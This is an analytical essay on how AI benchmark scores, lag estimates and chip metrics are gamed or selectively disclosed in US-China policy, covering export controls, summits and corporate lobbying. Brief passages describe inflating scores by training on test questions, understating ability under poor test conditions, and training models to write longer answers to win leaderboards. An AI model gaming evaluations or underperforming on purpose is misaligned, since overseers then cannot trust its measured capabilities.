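# Gaming and Strategic Disclosure of AI Capability Indicators in International Politics

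## What AI capability indicators measure and how they came to matter in diplomacy

An AI capability indicator is a published figure meant to show how capable a model, firm or country is at AI. Examples include test scores, global rankings, estimates of how many months China trails the United States, and the speed of a country's best chips. Engineers and market analysts produce most of these figures to compare products. Since early 2025, officials have also used them to argue about which chips American firms may sell to China, what Washington and Beijing should negotiate, and whose technology other countries should adopt.

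When an indicator can affect such decisions, people have a reason to influence it. Gaming an indicator means changing its value without changing the ability it is meant to measure, for example by training a model on the test questions. Strategic disclosure means choosing what to reveal, when and to whom, to influence other people's decisions. It can work even when all the numbers are accurate.

### From a test score to a state decision

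An evaluator gives a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and counts how many the model solves. One benchmark covers only a narrow skill, so the evaluator or a ranking firm combines several into a single score. An analyst then compares the scores of the best American and Chinese models and converts the difference into time. If a Chinese model released in September matches the score an American model reached in January, the analyst describes China as "eight months behind". An official cites that figure in a speech or hearing as a reason to tighten or loosen a rule.

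When an official cites a capability figure, the audience does not hear which tasks the evaluator chose, how much weight each one carried, or which model represented a whole country. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), a Reuters briefing from the week before the September summit in Washington, set two such figures side by side. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that China was three to six months behind. More recently, the US Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. Sacks was talking about Chinese models in general and the department about a single one, so the two figures do not show that China had slipped back, though a reader could easily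 conclude that it had.

Sacks's figure also stayed in use for more than a year. He gave it in June 2025, and the White House then clarified that he meant only models, since Chinese chips were still one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* quoted the figure in January 2026 against the president's claim of a large lead, and Reuters repeated it that September, fifteen months after the remark. An estimate of a few months' lag cannot stay current for that long, but people kept quoting this one because it was short and attributed to an official.

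Legislators receive the same kind of evidence. In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's top models "several months or more" behind American ones and cited American leads on benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning, code generation and long multi-step tasks.

### The main kinds of indicator

The simplest capability indicator is a score on a single benchmark. If a model solves 400 of 500 programming problems, it scores 80 percent. That score applies to those problems and the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. The same model will usually score higher if the tester allows five attempts per problem instead of one.

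Human-preference leaderboards do without right answers. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operator turns many thousands of these votes into ratings, often on the scale that chess players use, where the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

On that scale, a 100-point lead means voters choose the leading model about 64 percent of the time. They may prefer an answer because it is correct, or because it is friendly and well laid out.

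A combined index averages several benchmarks, so its rankings depend on how each benchmark is weighted. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, while model B scores 70 and 76. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 73, but if coding counts double, B leads by 74 to 70. Rankings also depend on the date. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American firms had released stronger models.

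Lag expresses a difference in capability as a length of time. The analyst picks a level of performance and measures the time between the leader's first release of a model at that level and the rival's. Only released models count, which biases the measure. If an American laboratory holds a finished model back for four months while its Chinese rival releases at once, the measured lag will be four months shorter than the real one.

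A percentage gap between two models is less exact than it looks because it can be described in several ways. If one model scores 80 percent and another scores 76, the second is four points behind, scores 5 percent lower, and makes 20 percent more errors (24 failures per hundred tasks against 20). A speaker can truthfully cite whichever figure suits the argument.

Training cost is an indicator of efficiency. The usual estimate multiplies the number of chips by the hours they run and the hourly rental price per chip, so 2,000 chips running for 1,000 hours at $2 an hour cost $4 million. This estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the price of buying the chips. A low figure suggests that a laboratory can do a great deal with little hardware, and so that restricting its access to hardware may do less to slow it down.

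Chip performance is the only indicator discussed here that is written directly into law. American rules use "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. A maker of weaker chips can wire more of them together, so comparing whole systems can give a different result from comparing single chips.

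### Compute, export controls, open weights and distillation

Compute is the quantity of calculation used to train or run a model, or the chips that supply it. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2025) estimated that the compute used in a leading training run had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. This is why the United States has aimed its export controls, the rules limiting what firms may sell abroad, at chips. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product, and restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. These rules were meant to hinder China from developing or running AI models at scale.

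*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, argued that it is a mistake to read a strong Chinese score as evidence that the controls have failed. A country short of chips can still concentrate enough of them to train one excellent model, but it cannot train many at once or serve them to a whole economy. The commentary predicted that China would match American models during 2025 and recommended that policymakers watch total compute, of which its chart gave the United States 77 percent and China 12 percent. Its text describes the American advantage as "roughly 10 times", although the chart's figures put it nearer six. Total compute may well be a better guide to national strength than a leaderboard, but it is also an estimate.

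The terms "open-weight" and "distillation" also recur in the dispute. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so outsiders can test the model without asking its maker. Most Americans who describe China as ahead mean that it leads in open-weight models. Clement Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said in August 2026 that China was winning in this category and was probably not far off at the frontier. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger and more expensive one. The Straits Times reported that the US government accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of copying American products in this way, after a similar accusation in April. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "baseless".

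Distillation makes every indicator of national capability harder to interpret, because a test score measures what a model can do but not where the ability came from. An official who believes the accusation that Chinese developers distilled American models will read a high Chinese score as a sign of dependence on those models, while one who doubts it will read the same score as a sign that China no longer needs them.

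### Chip export rules

The perceived gap changed abruptly in January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the 20th, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) credited the release with a general reassessment of the competition. Sacks described the effect on official thinking in an interview that The Japan Times carried that June, saying "we realized that they are only months behind". According to TrendForce, he also argued that tight limits on chip sales to allies could push those countries towards Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

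The best-documented case of an indicator shaping a decision came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), citing one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, reported that he allowed the sale because he had concluded it carried less risk, given that Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, also drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, added that officials had reviewed the performance of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips, and had concluded that Huawei could make a few million of those chips in 2026.

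In TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, Sacks called the H200 a "lagging" chip and said that taking market share from Huawei with such chips was "part of our calculation". The administration also justified the sale by citing the H200's 18-month lag behind Nvidia's latest products. So officials were relying on both a small gap between Huawei and Nvidia, which seemed to make a ban pointless, and a larger gap between the H200 and Nvidia's best chips, which seemed to make a sale safe.

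It is unclear whether the first of those gaps was real. McGuire compared the two companies' published product plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and on course to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. His high assumption for Huawei's 2026 output was two million chips, a little below what officials reportedly expected, and he calculated that even this would yield about 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. He also noted that the Commerce Department had estimated China's 2025 output at only 200,000 chips. The H200 case is good evidence that a perceived gap played a part in the decision, but much weaker evidence that anyone had measured the gap well. Nvidia had also been pressing for sales to regain a large market, and the reporting does not show how much each influenced the decision.

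The legal text differs from the reporting. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, replaced its presumption of refusing advanced chip sales to China and Macau with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications before shipment, and sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. The rule's background section refers to preserving American technological superiority and does not mention Huawei. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the reason for the change was to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

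By November 2026, the official US description of Chinese chips had reversed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), said China was "probably many years behind" as it tried to build its own chip supply. Yet the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could license, under a policy that had been justified partly by officials' reported view that Huawei was comparable.

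Not every chip rule depends on a view of the gap. In mid-November the administration restricted Chinese customers' remote use of American chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented the measure as closing a loophole in existing controls and cited no ranking or lag. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The strong Chinese models of that summer may have made the loophole look more urgent, but that is inference.

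### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. AI came up at all three meetings. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

In Beijing the delegations discussed "guardrails", including a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. David Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent thought China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026) quotes Bessent calling the Chinese "substantially behind us". Two months later, with a first formal AI dialogue under Trump in preparation, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that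 Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Each side treated the other's interest in talking as proof of its own strength. The two explanations cannot both be complete, and neither is evidence of why either government wanted to talk.

The September summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a promise of faster work on military crisis communications, but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the summit, Bessent had spoken of more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the clearest case in the sequence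 of a leader citing the gap between the two countries as a reason to decline something.

Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and insisted that the competition for supremacy had no bearing on it. This seems sound because an incident hotline and human control of weapons are useful no matter which country leads or by how much.

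The gap was a well-documented talking point at these meetings, and Trump cited it as a reason for restraint in negotiation. Its effect on what the governments agreed can only be inferred. None of the outcomes they announced includes an agreed estimate of the lag, and no binding international agreement is known to rely on a shared index of AI capability. Exchanging testing methods could eventually lead to common measurements, but in November the governments were still far from that.

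### Third countries as AI partners

Governments outside the United States and China must decide whose chips, cloud services and models to build on, and both powers compete to be chosen. China concluded AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The American export-control office restated a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) observed that Southeast Asia has become a particular focus of both efforts.

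Perceptions of the gap feed into this contest, at least on the American side. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described an American lead that had shrunk from about three years in 2022 to months after DeepSeek R1, and then "seemingly" to weeks in July 2026 with new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. One question this raised in Washington was how to drive adoption of American AI abroad. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which disclosed that Alibaba owns it. The estimate of weeks did not hold up for long on the public rankings, where Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth place by September.

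The chip rules are in tension with an American campaign for adoption. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the November measure added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the measure classed as carrying a higher risk of diversion. The United States would want to win over these countries in such a campaign, and Sacks had warned in 2025 that restrictions on friendly buyers would create openings for Huawei. How serious that risk is depends on how good the Chinese alternative looks to the buyer.

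Xi's own pitch made little use of rankings. The day before the summit, he told business leaders in Shenzhen that large models had emerged "in large numbers" and that innovations had reached millions of households, according to the translation quoted in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). Breadth of use, price, finance and diplomatic ties may matter more to a government with a small budget than a place on a leaderboard. The evidence that indicators have influence is weakest for third countries' choice of partner. Efforts to court these countries are documented, as is American worry about the gap, but there is no documented case of a third country choosing its partner because of a published score or lag.

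### Inflating, understating, timing and withholding

Actors can shape these perceptions in four ways, two of which are inflating and understating a figure. A developer can inflate a figure above its model's true ability by training the model on the test questions, or by running a test many times and publishing the best result. It can understate that ability by testing the model under deliberately poor conditions, so that a regulator sees less to worry about.

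Timing means choosing when to release an accurate figure. For example, a laboratory might release a strong model just before a summit or a vote on export rules so that the result is fresh in officials' minds. Withholding means keeping a result, or the whole model, from the public or from everyone outside a selected group.

Each charge needs different proof. Outsiders who can run the model can often expose an inflated score by testing the model again on new tasks. Understating is harder to catch, because a poor result may only mean that the tester failed to draw out what the model can do. When the charge is about timing, outsiders can see the release date but not the motive, and firms have ordinary commercial reasons for releasing when they do. Outsiders cannot check a withheld result unless its owner later publishes it or somebody leaks it.

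## Who gains when the gap looks wide or narrow

Outsiders can rarely prove why a company published a figure when it did, but they can work out what it stood to gain. Most public statements about the gap between American and Chinese AI come from firms and governments whose money or bargaining power depends on its size. Speakers also often switch between the gap in models and the much larger gap in chips without saying so, so it matters which one they mean.

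The table sets out incentives, which exist whether or not an actor has ever acted on them.

| Actor | What it gains if China looks close | What it gains if China looks far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | An argument that export controls have failed and only cost it sales | Orders from customers who want the best chips |
| American developers that favour export controls | A reason to tighten the controls now | Evidence that the controls work |
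| American developers seeking lighter regulation or subsidy | A reason to remove rules and finance data centres | Customers and investors who want the leading product |
| Chinese developers raising money | Investors, users and recruits | A case for more chips and state support |
| Huawei | Orders at home and abroad | American bans that keep Nvidia out of its home market |
| US government | Support for new spending, looser rules or tighter controls | Credit for its policies and a stronger hand in negotiations |
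| Chinese government | Prestige, foreign partners and a case that controls are futile | Support at home for spending on self-sufficiency |

Every actor can gain from both a wide gap and a narrow one because it faces several audiences, each making a different decision. Nvidia does best if companies choosing chips think its products are far ahead, while senators considering export controls think Chinese chips are close enough that the controls would achieve little. It can encourage both beliefs without lying, since a chip can be much worse than Nvidia's best and still good enough to train a strong model.

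### Nvidia's case for selling to China

In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May, reported that the restriction had led to a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders, was expected to reduce the following quarter's sales by about $8 billion, and had closed off a market that the company thought would grow to nearly $50 billion.

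On that call the chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that China's AI "moves on with or without US chips". He called the assumption behind American policy, that China could not make AI chips, "clearly wrong", and argued that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition only made them stronger abroad. The finance chief, Colette Kress, also described Nvidia's lead, reporting a test in which the company's newest system did up to 30 times as much work as one built from H200 chips. She said the new system had nine times as many chips, so the improvement per chip was roughly threefold.

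Huang's remark about Chinese chipmaking is literally true, because Huawei makes AI chips. But supporters of the controls mostly ask how many it can make and how good they are, and on those questions McGuire's figures contradict what the remark implies.

Huang went further that November, telling the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race," according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised energy for companies that used Chinese chips. Later the same day he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and urged the United States to win over developers worldwide. Nvidia says half of the world's AI researchers are in China, so winning over developers worldwide would include selling there. The first remark supported a request for lighter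 regulation and the second a request for wider markets, and neither was a measurement of the gap.

By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but China was turning the chip away. Huang now said that the Chinese had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", as quoted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* (Fox Business). This is a good argument against the controls, but it also gives Nvidia a convenient explanation for why its chip is not selling.

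### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, called for the opposite policy in *2028*, a paper it released on 14 May 2026. The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028, one in which American models lead by 12 to 24 months and another in which Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to policy. It asked the US government to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI.

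Anthropic estimated that American models were currently "at least several months ahead", though it called such estimates uncertain. By contrast, it said the gap in chips "appears to be widening", with Huawei on course to produce 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The argument depends on Chinese models being close enough to cause alarm and Chinese chip supply being far enough behind for controls to be effective.

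Anthropic connected the two by saying that Chinese laboratories keep up through talent, smuggled chips, rented foreign computers and the copying of American models. This may be right, but it lets a supporter of controls read a strong Chinese model as proof of loopholes and a weak one as proof that the controls work. A fairer test would be whether the lag grows after enforcement tightens, and the November 2026 restriction on remote computing may eventually make that test possible.

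ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter critique, accused the company of unfounded confidence and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic did address one objection, that controls push China to build its own chip industry. It answered that Beijing had launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that these programmes had still not closed the gap. That answer covers how the effort began, but not whether the controls have since made Chinese buyers more willing to put up with domestic chips.

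Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones. It also cites safety, arguing that laboratories in a close race feel pressure to release models without proper precautions. Both motives lead to the same request, so readers cannot tell from the request which matters more.

### OpenAI's changing measure

OpenAI used the gap to support a much longer list of requests. On 13 March, less than two months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs wrote to the White House science office that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing" (Lehane, 2025). A page earlier, he had described R1's reasoning as "at best on par with several US models". A company would want its customers to see a cheaper rival that way.

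Lehane paired nearly every request in the submission with a Chinese advantage. State legislatures had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and he wanted federal law to override them because state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He argued that China was unlikely to respect copyright, so American developers needed a secure right to train on copyrighted works; without it, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Because China could raise enormous sums, he wanted Washington to help finance data centres with tax credits, loans and promises to buy computing capacity. He also proposed keeping China barred from advanced chips while lifting the limits on how many chips friendly countries could buy.

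Lehane (2025) wrote to the same office again on 27 October. This time he began by saying that the United States led the world in AI and that the danger was an "electron gap". China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, along with wider tax credits, grants and loan guarantees for manufacturers. Senator Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited this submission in a letter to OpenAI and worried that the company was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees".

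In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In a letter to congressional leaders that May, Lehane (2026) presented "strategic compute" as a matter of national security.

The gap OpenAI described changed with what it was asking for. It cited China's advantage in data when discussing copyright and its advantage in electricity when discussing construction. The electricity figures may be accurate, but they are at best an indirect indicator of AI capability because new power stations serve a whole economy. An official who hears that America is "behind" needs to ask whether the claim refers to data, electricity or AI capability itself.

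### DeepSeek R1 as evidence for opposite policies

After R1's release, both sides of the export-control debate started from roughly the same facts: a Chinese laboratory with restricted access to chips had come close to American performance at a lower reported cost. The Brookings commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. Scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use computing resources more efficiently, while American chip companies lost sales.

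Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion in an essay reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He accepted that DeepSeek had in some respects come close to the American frontier, and wrote that this made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He had already been calling for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, so his view did not originate with R1.

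The two arguments differ over what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. As a simplification, suppose that what a laboratory can achieve depends on its effective compute:

effective compute = number of chips × efficiency with which it uses them.

Suppose a laboratory would have had 100 chips and an efficiency of 1 without controls, giving it 100 units. The controls leave it with 25 chips, and the shortage pushes its engineers to double their efficiency, so it has 50 units. That is half of what it would have had without controls, but if a good model needs 45 units, the laboratory can still build one, and an observer may conclude that the controls failed. The controls would have helped the laboratory on balance only if the shortage had raised efficiency more than fourfold. If the engineers would have doubled their efficiency anyway, the laboratory lost even more, because it would have had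 200 units without the controls.

R1 alone could not show whether the controls were failing. That depends on how severe the chip shortage was and how much of R1's efficiency came from it, and test scores measure neither. The Brookings argument is stronger if the controls were meant to stop China from producing any model near the frontier, since R1 was such a model, while Amodei's is stronger if they were meant to limit how much AI China could develop and run. The calculation also leaves out a slower effect that Huang stressed, which is that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and so helps them supply more chips later.

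Others drew different lessons from R1. Lehane saw it as a reason to lighten regulation and secure training data. Huang told investors that reasoning models like R1 need hundreds to thousands of times more output per task than earlier chatbots, which made R1's success good news for chip sales. In written testimony to the House committee on China, Mahmood called R1 the product of the "first highly publicized distillation attack", a view that made Chinese access to American models the urgent problem.

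### Chinese firms and the two governments

A Chinese developer gains from appearing near the frontier when it seeks investors or customers, and from stressing shortage when it needs chips. Anthropic reported that leading Chinese laboratories name scarce computing power as a chief constraint, and that an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". These statements deserve some weight, although Anthropic selected them for a paper asking for tighter controls. The paper also suggested that the people in China calling controls futile were mainly officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". The same suspicion applies to executives who complain of a shortage, since they may want licences from Washington or money from Beijing.

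Huawei's incentives are less clear. A reputation for strong chips wins it orders, but it can also bring a competitor back into its home market, as the reported reasoning behind the H200 decision suggests. Huawei might therefore do better to look weak to American audiences and keep that market protected. This is an inference from its incentives, not a documented strategy.

The American government has used both portrayals. Sacks's claim that Chinese models were only slightly behind supported his case for looser chip sales, while Bessent's claim that Chinese chips were far behind suited a government negotiating from strength. A 2026 memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, partly combined the two. As ASIS International summarised it, foreign developers that copy American models can release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost, and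 so undermine the American market. In this account the Chinese products are weaker than they look but still a serious commercial threat. Both can be true, because customers may well buy a somewhat worse model at a much lower price.

Beijing gains abroad when the gap looks narrow, because Chinese technology then looks like a safer choice for partner governments and American controls look pointless. At home, a gap that looks wide can justify its spending on chips.

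### Weighing an interested claim

These interests do not make the claims false. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race*, observed that Huang might have a vested interest in calling China strong but was not the only one doing so. Warner (2025), in *Warner’s Statement on Trump’s Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*, attacked the administration's approach as "haphazard and transactional" but agreed with Nvidia that the competition would be decided by whose technology the world adopted.

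The objection to Huang as a witness is narrower. One critic, quoted by Brown, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*, said that for "objective advice" on selling American technology to China, "he's not it". Someone who would make a claim whether or not it were true gives listeners little reason to change their minds. In terms of probability:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of it if false).

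Suppose a listener thinks Chinese chips are equally likely to be good or poor. A company that profits from calling them good might do so 90 percent of the time if they are good and 80 percent of the time if they are poor. Its claim raises the listener's belief that they are good only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose the speaker loses money by praising Chinese chips, and would praise them 30 percent of the time if they were good and 3 percent if they were poor. The same claim now raises the listener's belief from 50 to 91 percent.

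This reasoning underlies the test of statements against interest, which comes from the law of evidence. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they may admit one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. An analyst applying the test to AI asks what the speaker lost by making the statement, and whether silence or denial was a realistic alternative.

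DeepSeek acknowledged a lag when it released its V4 model in April 2026. In a passage of its technical report reproduced by Willison, a software developer, DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell "marginally short" of the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, suggesting a development path that "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* pointed out that such frankness is unusual at a launch, because developers tend to stress the comparisons they win. A firm that wants users and investors has little reason to invent a lag, so the admission is good evidence that there was one.

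DeepSeek's admission that it trails by three to six months is weaker evidence of the lag's size. A gap that small still makes a laboratory short of chips look good, and the statement rested on reasoning benchmarks alone. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* repeated it as a statement about V4 in general and found it broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap "feels further". CAISI, which put V4 Pro about eight months behind, compared results on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported with results on others it had not. DeepSeek had reason to understate its lag, and the outside estimates suggest that it did, so the admission is most useful as a minimum estimate.

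V4's developer also had little to gain by falsely claiming to have caught up. Anyone could download the model and test it, so outsiders would soon have exposed the claim. Admitting a modest lag may also have helped, for instance by showing Chinese officials how much a shortage of chips was holding the developer back.

The clearest American example concerns smuggling, which bears on the gap indirectly. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The admission hurt him because it gave senators a reason to tighten the rules and was hard to reconcile with his remark in May that China did not need American chips. Smugglers do not take such risks for goods that nobody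 wants, though some Chinese firms may prefer Nvidia's chips even if the country as a whole has enough of its own.

But smuggling had become difficult to deny. In March, federal prosecutors had charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Within days, Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's earlier remarks on the subject had influenced its decision to license sales (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). At the December hearing, Warren accused him of having lied to justify those sales (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reported that he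 "now believes" smuggling is happening, which prosecutors had alleged for more than eight months. His statement is believable, but it added little to what was already public and did not indicate how many chips had reached China.

OpenAI's statement that the lead is "not wide and is narrowing" fails the test because Lehane addressed it to officials whose help he wanted, and a narrow lead was more useful to him with that audience. It looks like another admission because a company does not normally announce that a rival is catching up.

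An analyst who misjudges the audience will therefore misjudge the speaker's interest, and some audiences are private. A sincere statement can also be wrong, because a laboratory may misjudge rivals whose best models are unreleased. The test becomes less reliable as speakers learn that people apply it. If readers reward candour, a developer can concede a small lag to make its other claims more believable, and the concession is then no longer against its interest.

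## Why a measure tells less as more depends on it

Benchmark scores, like candid admissions, become less reliable once people know that decisions depend on them. Economists and other social scientists described this problem decades before anyone tested a language model.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between measures of money and income had broken down, and in most countries the measure chosen as the target had fared worst. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it "for control purposes".

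In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his law "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and accepts that the oil shock and other disturbances explain some of the decline. The law is now best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target want to show they met it, so they may tolerate manipulation by the firms they regulate. A government that has defended a chip policy with a capability indicator has a similar reason not to examine the indicator closely.

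The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed the broader law that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In Chicago, he observed, people trusted census figures more than voting figures, even though officials guarded the voting process with elaborate precautions and the census with very few. He thought this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while little had depended on the census until recently.

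Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his cases closely resembles the gaming of AI benchmarks. A school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped measuring what the pupils had learned, and the teaching got worse. Similarly, an AI laboratory that moves its best engineers from research to benchmark preparation risks making its scores less informative and its research worse.

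### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways that selecting or rewarding high scores can break the link between a score and the ability it is meant to measure. They call these regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the last requires anyone to game the measure.

Regressional failure comes from chance. A score reflects both ability and luck, so the model with the highest score has usually been lucky. Suppose ability varies across models with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4 points, and luck with one of 3 points. Ability then accounts for 16 / (16 + 9), or 64 percent, of the variation in scores, so a model that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 6.4 points above average in ability. An analyst who knows these figures can correct for luck, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently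 the easiest form to beat. The effect still matters when analysts compare the best Chinese model with the best American one, because the country that tests more models has more chances of a lucky top score.

Extremal failure happens when scores move outside the range where they were informative. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. When models solve between 30 and 70 percent of a benchmark's tasks, a higher score usually means a better model. Once the best models solve nearly all of them, the remaining failures may come mostly from mistakes in the answer key, and a one-point lead may not reflect any difference in ability. This can also happen with tests designed for people. A person who wins programming contests is usually a good programmer, but a model can beat every human contestant and still be poor at maintaining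 a large program.

Causal failure occurs when someone raises the measure by changing something that does not improve the underlying ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality. If a developer trains a model just to write more, its answers get longer but no better. A leaderboard whose voters associate length with quality will then overrate the model, and the developer may sincerely believe it has improved.

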